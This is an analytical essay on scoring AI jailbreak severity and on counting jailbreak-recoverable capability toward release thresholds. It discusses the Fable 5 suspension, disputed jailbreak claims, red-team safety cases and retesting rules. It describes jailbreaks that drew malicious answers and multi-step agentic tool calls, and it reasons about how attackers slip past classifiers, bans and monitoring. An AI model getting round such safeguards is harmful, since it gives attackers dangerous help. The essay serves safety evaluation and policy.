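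The opposing argument is that even a harmless answer can be evidence that a safeguard has failed, and the next answer may be harmful. The government may have reasoned this way, but that is a guess without its letter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that narrow jailbreaks on high-risk subjects are still dangerous, and they mention the Fable 5 case as an alleged example of a narrow jailbreak.

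Testing by the UK AI Security Institute gives this argument some support. On the day of Fable 5's release, Xander Davies wrote that he and a colleague had developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that got malicious answers to single questions. In posts quoted by The Stack, he added that two more days of work had extended it to "sometimes allow for multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls". A severity rating made after the first few hours would have missed these multi-step tool calls, the part most useful for a real attack.

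Three days later, Anthropic wrote that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced only benign answers or minor findings with no uplift specific to Mythos. Both statements can be true if the malicious answers contained nothing that other models couldn't provide. Davies's posts describe what the model would do but don't establish how much it helped.

Vassilev's proof doesn't settle the disagreement either, because it only addresses whether a bypass exists. A developer also needs to know how long a bypass takes to find and how far it extends. A sensible procedure would give testers a fixed amount of time to try extending a reported jailbreak to harder tasks before anyone rates its capability gain as zero. Under the CJS draft, a reviewer who skips this step could close a finding as informational based only on the examples the finder happened to include.

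A finding that deserves more investigation doesn't necessarily justify withdrawing the model. The developer can block the technique, watch for accounts that use it, or restrict one kind of task while testers determine how serious the jailbreak is. The June directive left Anthropic with few such options because it applied to both models at once and took effect immediately.

### The jailbreak claimed at launch

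Another disagreement from Fable 5's first days was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator, known online for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents to write prompts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny published screenshots of answers on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

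Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It said that Pliny had gotten the model past its conversational refusals without defeating the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. According to the company, some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous content.

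The point about classifiers matters less than the other two, because someone who receives dangerous instructions poses the same danger to the public whether or not a classifier triggered. It is important to know whether the answers came from Fable 5, since the service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but the best evidence is in Anthropic's logs, which outsiders can't see. Independent experts could check whether the answers were useful if they had the full text.

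In its reply, Anthropic treated serious harm as part of the definition of a jailbreak, but its later framework includes minor jailbreaks and has a level for findings with no capability gain. If Anthropic's facts are right, Pliny did find a jailbreak under that framework, and it would rate CJS-0. The alleged system prompt wouldn't count, because Anthropic excludes techniques that only reveal system prompts, and it publishes its own.

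### Who should do the scoring

Developers have the logs, the unguarded models and the staff to rate a jailbreak quickly. They also have a reason to rate it low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers usually grade submissions against rubrics the finders can't see, and that a top-severity finding at one company might get a very low rating at another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and says that even with those working relationships, companies dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings and set their own timelines for fixes.

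The two support the CJS scale and want developers to publish rubrics for other dangerous subjects too. If a developer grades its own findings, they would let the finder appeal to an independent expert. The company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include these decisions, so that a habit of underrating jailbreaks would be visible. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify all affected companies and coordinate publication. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has played a similar role for software vulnerabilities since 1988.

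For now, access to the evidence depends on the subject. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. People who report jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons must be accepted into a separate program and keep their findings secret unless Anthropic consents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the size of the risks. Keeping a working weapons jailbreak private is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how Anthropic graded its severity.

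Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, own it. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, called AIVSS. The author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS, along with people from NIST, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale to OWASP would therefore reduce the developers' control over it, but they would still have some influence.

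Resilient Cyber also warns against relying on any single severity score. CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, runs from 0 to 10, but its base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the affected system does. For years, US federal agencies used those scores to set repair deadlines, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced them with a decision procedure that includes more of this context. Similarly, the same jailbreak could have very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls live infrastructure. The developer can rate what the technique unlocks, but the organization using the model knows what else an attacker could reach through it.

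A government could also do the scoring, since it has access to classified information about attackers and doesn't sell the models. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. But in June officials acted without publishing a severity rating or a technical explanation, so outsiders could not check their judgment, just as they cannot check a developer's.

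In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modeled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of the four CJS axes. A common system would let developers compare findings, but the forum represents the developers, so they would still own the scale used to rate jailbreaks of their own models.

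## Deciding whether recoverable capability counts toward a threshold

Releasing a model involves two decisions that people often confuse. The first is whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy or the law requires stronger protection. The second is whether the safeguards make release acceptable. A model far above a threshold can still be acceptable to release if its safeguards are strong enough. A developer who places a model below the threshold because it refuses dangerous requests has confused the two decisions, and may then never test how well the refusals hold.

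### Which score each framework uses

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The evidence included a perfect score on a public test of exploit writing and a browser attack that Astra built during an expert-led assessment. The benchmark results came from the access level for vetted defenders, not the default settings. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards made the risk low enough for release, partly because the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

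With its default settings, Astra completed only 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks. If OpenAI had used those settings for the first decision, Astra would have looked almost harmless and might never have received the extra protections that made its score so low.

The two decisions are also separate in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and Critical models must also meet this standard during development. OpenAI uses "threat models that take our safeguards into account" to judge how likely severe harm is. In May 2026, it still called this framework the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, noted that the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to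 Critical models. For Astra, OpenAI wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems, but it gave no numerical limit.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, a model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The wording doesn't mention safeguards, but it must refer to what the model can do without them, because reaching the threshold is what calls for safeguards. The developer should then make a "strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require showing that the safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A jailbreak that the developer blocks after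 two days might not count as sustainable.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make the strong argument, and it expects to do so itself but doesn't guarantee it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, versions of the policy before February 2026 committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Now Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that estimate the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

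The policy also uses different baselines for the two decisions. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace a scarce specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote says that "otherwise" could mean, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, better free models can't make a new model look less capable. When deciding whether to go ahead, however, Anthropic may argue that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

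Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework critical capability levels. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the model has it, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are adequate. The developer's choice of argument therefore depends on the model's full ability, including what it normally refuses to do.

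Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, define risk tiers by what a model can do. They then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case safeguards fail. The tiers may also include risk estimates, so a company could partly combine the two decisions.

OpenAI has also started to develop safety cases, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) covers training runs rather than misuse by customers, and calls such cases an "aspirational north star". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and external deployment. The capability users can recover by jailbreaking matters mainly for external deployment, since researchers inside the company may have access to less restricted versions of the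 models.

The frameworks broadly agree that a model's full ability should determine whether it meets a threshold. They are much less clear about how recovered capability should count in the decision to release the model, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states how much recovery is acceptable.

### Three ways to count

One rule is to count the full ability of the helpful-only model. The best argument for it is that safeguards can fail suddenly, so a low score under attack may last only until someone finds the right prompt. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the refusals and avoid the developer's filters. The full-ability score also doesn't depend on the testers' skill, so a developer can't lower it by hiring weak testers.

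If the same score also decides release, though, safeguards don't affect the decision. OpenAI would have had to withhold Astra from the public however well it resisted attack, and developers would have little reason to improve their safeguards.

A tester could instead count only what attackers recovered in tests. The public gets the guarded model, and an ability that nobody can reach through it does no harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. This rule rewards safeguards that work. Under it, testers must measure the model's score under attack, since Zhu and colleagues advise against assuming that a jailbreak will make the model much less capable.

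The remaining option is to weight what attackers recover by the effort it takes and the chance of getting caught. Anthropic used this reasoning to defend Fable 5 in its June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present, and that it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or require a lot of resources to find, and to detect the ones that succeed. If every model can be broken eventually, a long enough test will find high recovery on all of them. Counting only recovered ability would then give nearly the same result as counting full ability, and good safeguards would differ from bad ones mainly in how much effort an attack takes.

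### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a policy sets two thresholds on a test of a hundred dangerous tasks. A score of 45 requires strong safeguards, and a score of 70 requires the strictest available. A model scores 80 without safeguards. Expert testers, given forty hours, find a jailbreak and score 65. An attacker without the model scores 30.

Suppose also that only 40% of likely attackers would keep trying long enough to find such a jailbreak, and that the developer would stop half of them before they get anything useful. One attacker in five then reaches 65, and the rest stay at 30.

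| What counts | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ability | Helpful-only model | 80 | Above both thresholds |
| Ability recovered in tests | Best attack in forty hours | 65 | Above the lower threshold only |
| Ability weighted by effort and detection | 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 30 | 37 | Below both thresholds |

The weighted score is also the least stable. If someone publishes the jailbreak, every attacker can use it without a long search. If detection stays the same, half of them reach 65, and the weighted score rises to 47.5, which puts the unchanged model over the lower threshold.

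An average can also hide the most capable attackers. No attacker in the example scores the average of 37. If a hundred people try, twenty of them reach 65. If 60 is enough to build a weapon, a reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that nobody could build one. It makes more sense to average the harm that attackers could do than to average their scores.

I would therefore use full ability for the threshold. It is the easiest of the three to measure consistently, and the threshold is meant to trigger safeguards before anyone knows how well they will work. To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to estimate the expected harm with the safeguards in place, and the ability recovered in tests is one input to that estimate.

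### From evasion time to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could make that estimate. Its example concerns novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with help from an AI assistant.

The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, whose members are paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to answer these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). For each tester, this produces a curve showing how many requests they got answered after a given time spent trying to get past the safeguards.

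Account bans need a separate test, because constantly banning testers would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines the size of the penalty. The developer then combines both teams' results to estimate E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

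The next step is to work out how much this delay reduces an attacker's chance of success. Experts estimate p_unguarded(t), the chance that a novice succeeds after working for time t with an unguarded assistant, and Q, the number of dangerous requests the novice makes per day. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, a novice who makes five requests a day needs 40 days to make 200 requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the novice needs 100 days to reach the chance of success they would have had after 40 days without the safeguards.

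Many novices would give up before then. Experts therefore also estimate how long novices are willing to work, as a probability distribution f(t). The expected harm per year is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates this with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (In the paper's formula for no assistant, the curve for the unguarded one appears instead, evidently by mistake.)

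In an invented case, novices make ten attempts a year and work for 80 days on average, and each success causes $1 billion in damage. Each day of work adds 0.01 percentage points to their chance of success without an assistant and 0.05 points with an unguarded one.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.80% | $80 million | None |
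| Unguarded assistant | 4.00% | $400 million | $320 million |
| Guarded, one jailbreak that takes ten hours to find | 3.94% | $394 million | $314 million |
| Guarded, two days of evasion for each day of work | 1.33% | $133 million | $53 million |

If the developer's limit is $100 million of added damage per year, only the last row is acceptable. The ten-hour jailbreak takes little more than one working day out of eighty, so safeguards that can be bypassed this way remove 2% of the added harm, while safeguards that delay the attacker throughout the project remove 83%.

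The formula fails when evasion takes a very long time. If each day of work requires five days of evasion, the formula gives the novice a 0.67% chance of success, which is lower than without the assistant. A real novice would stop using the assistant, so the added harm should be zero rather than negative.

### What is measured and what is judged

Most of the inputs to this calculation are expert judgments:

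| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time to evade the safeguards | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to bans | Measured by a separate team, with expert adjustments for illegal methods |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant, and requests per day | Judged by experts, using capability tests |
| Chance of success without an assistant | Judged by experts |
| Time novices will spend, number of attempts and damage per success | Judged by experts |

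Experts also judge whether the test requests are representative. If they misjudge the number of attempts or the damage, the harm estimate is wrong by the same factor. For example, if they expect ten attempts a year and there are a hundred, the true harm is ten times the estimate, and more red-teaming won't correct the error. Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

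A developer can avoid part of this problem by dividing the added harm with safeguards by the added harm without them. In the last row of the invented example, $53 million of the $320 million in added harm, or one sixth, remains with safeguards. This fraction doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage per success, because both cancel out. It resembles the recovered share, but measures harm instead of correct answers. It is still partly an estimate, because it depends on how long novices are willing to work and on their estimated chances of success. But it is better than the dollar amounts for comparing two sets of safeguards.

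Deciding whether to release a model still requires the dollar amounts, because removing five sixths of the risk may be enough if the risk is small but not if it is huge.

The focus on novices also limits where a developer can use this safety case. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns teams with millions of dollars and recently trained PhDs. A red team more skilled than the average novice may be less skilled than such a team, and jailbreaking that takes too long for one person may still be practical for an organization that can assign someone to it full-time.

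### Whether ten hours of jailbreaking is an obstacle

Critics of current safeguards argue that an expert can get past even a good one in about ten hours, while a weapons project takes months. The invented example supports their argument. If someone can find a universal jailbreak once and then use it freely, safeguards barely change the project's chance of success.

The usual arguments against counting recoverable capability toward a threshold are that the developer will detect the attacker, ban their accounts or patch the jailbreak, and that a long project needs help at many steps. These arguments hold only if the attacker has to keep spending effort to get around refusals, rather than doing it once.

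Account bans can slow an attacker down considerably. Suppose a project needs 200 answers, each account lasts for 20 dangerous requests, and replacing an account takes five days. The attacker needs ten accounts, and replacing nine of them adds 45 days to a project that would otherwise take ten hours. But if the jailbreak also hides the requests from the classifiers, the developer may have no reason to ban anyone. Evaluators should therefore measure the delay from bans using the same jailbreak that produced the recovered answers.

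The chance of detection also depends on how many answers the attacker needs. If the developer has an independent 1% chance of noticing each request, it has an 87% chance of noticing at least one of 200. At 0.1% per request, this falls to 18%. Detections probably aren't independent, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time.

Patching can make a jailbreak that spreads online harder to use, but it does little against one that an attacker keeps private. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer updates its models every 24 hours to counter newly discovered jailbreaks and pays people to report them.

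Each of these measures has more chances to work when a user needs the model's help at many steps. But in cybersecurity, a few successful requests might be enough to cause significant harm, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to make when that is true.

I think the objection is right about refusals and classifiers that attackers have to beat only once. For long biological projects, bans and monitoring could raise the effort required well above ten hours, but a developer should get credit for that only after measuring it. The published hours for universal jailbreaks mostly measure how long it takes to find one, not how long someone can keep using it.

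### What red-teamers didn't find

A test gives a lower bound on how much capability attackers can recover, because others may recover more than the testers did. Clymer and colleagues try to allow for this by requiring red-team members to be more competent on average than individual novices, well paid for successes, and free of other incentives, such as shares in the company.

That means the test probably overestimates what a typical novice could recover, but the public is far larger than the red team. If each of 50 testers independently has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is a 61% chance that none of them finds one. If 10,000 members of the public then try, each with a 0.1% chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Once that person shares the jailbreak, the average novice's skill hardly matters. This is why Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after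 release, and want testers to look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets.

Automation could broaden internal searches. In October 2026, Anthropic met its goal of building a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. A developer can rerun such a system whenever its safeguards change, which is harder to arrange with hundreds of people.

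A developer can also use the overlap between two separate searches to estimate how many jailbreaks both missed, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. If one search finds 20 jailbreaks, the other finds 15, and five appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. The searches found 30 different jailbreaks between them, so about 30 remain. The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, but both searches tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Still, a small overlap would be a clear warning that the searches are far from complete.

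A developer can also leave a margin. If the estimated added damage is $90 million and the limit is $100 million, a slightly better attack would push the damage over the limit. A release decision should still hold if attackers turn out to be several times faster than the red team.

### When the results expire

A recovery score applies to one version of the model and its safeguards on the date of the test. New attacks can make the score too low, and retraining a classifier can raise or lower it. The threshold can also change, as it did in May 2026 when Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

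Clymer and colleagues suggest estimating how quickly a developer must respond by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices still need time to finish their projects, so with the example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the limit. The developer in their example promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem by improving the safeguards or restricting access.

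This gives a simple rule for retesting:

longest gap between tests = time until risk exceeds the limit − time needed to respond

In the example, the gap between tests can be at most two months, and less if the test takes several weeks. With tests every six months, a jailbreak that appeared just after one test could go unnoticed until the next and remain usable for another month. Risk would then be above the limit for four months. If the harm could happen within days, the formula gives a negative number, so no testing schedule is fast enough. The developer would have to rely on safeguards that stop the attack as it happens, or restrict access from the start.

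Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Between reports, it also analyzes any model it publicly deploys that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Its policy doesn't require a similar analysis when someone breaks an existing model's safeguards. Anthropic plans continuing red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence, so it may learn of a break much sooner than the next report, but readers might have to wait for that report to find out how the risk changed.

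A better rule would set an expiry date for each result and list the events that invalidate it sooner. A developer should retest when it changes the model, the classifiers or the account checks, and when anyone reports a jailbreak that works much more broadly than those already known. When a stronger free model becomes available, the developer should measure a new baseline but may not need to search for jailbreaks again.

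Each retest should include old attacks and a search for new ones. Rerunning old attacks shows whether the repairs still work, but a developer that has patched them all will score well even if new attacks are easy to find. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it against earlier jailbreaks and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The developer also needs to say in advance what it will do if the result is bad. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe would improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. A developer could also hold back its next model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. A pause on new releases doesn't reduce the risk from a model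 that people are already using, so a retesting rule should cover existing models too.

### Publishing both scores

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues for publishing scores with and without safeguards. Outsiders need the score with safeguards to judge how likely the safeguards are to fail, and the score without them to judge how bad a failure would be. A weak model with poor safeguards might look safe today, but a more capable successor with the same safeguards could be dangerous.

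As an illustration, FAR.AI compared four models against two arbitrary limits, 60% accuracy on questions about hazardous chemistry and 20% compliance with dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the questions. GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%, so only GPT-4o exceeded both limits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were below both. GPT-4o and o1 would have looked equally risky if judged only on accuracy, and o1 would have looked much like the two less knowledgeable models if judged only on compliance.

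The example is less convincing as a test of safeguards. The compliance rates don't show whether the answers were correct, and Brown and colleagues' results showed that a model that refuses plain requests may still be easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI itself recommends that companies report how well their safeguards resist attack.

OpenAI's figures for Astra come closer to what outsiders need, because they include scores on the same exploit tasks with both relaxed and ordinary safeguards. But the refusal rate under jailbreaks comes from different requests and doesn't count completed exploits. Readers would still need Astra's score on the exploit tasks under jailbreaks, and the attacker's score without Astra.

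Publishing all this could help attackers choose a target by showing them which models are worth breaking or stealing and which are easy to attack. That is a good reason to withhold the tasks, the jailbreaks and perhaps exact scores in the most dangerous subjects, but a weaker reason to withhold whether a model has crossed a threshold, which FAR.AI considers the minimum a company should disclose. FAR.AI also wants government institutes to have access to models without safeguards, so that someone outside the company can check unpublished scores.
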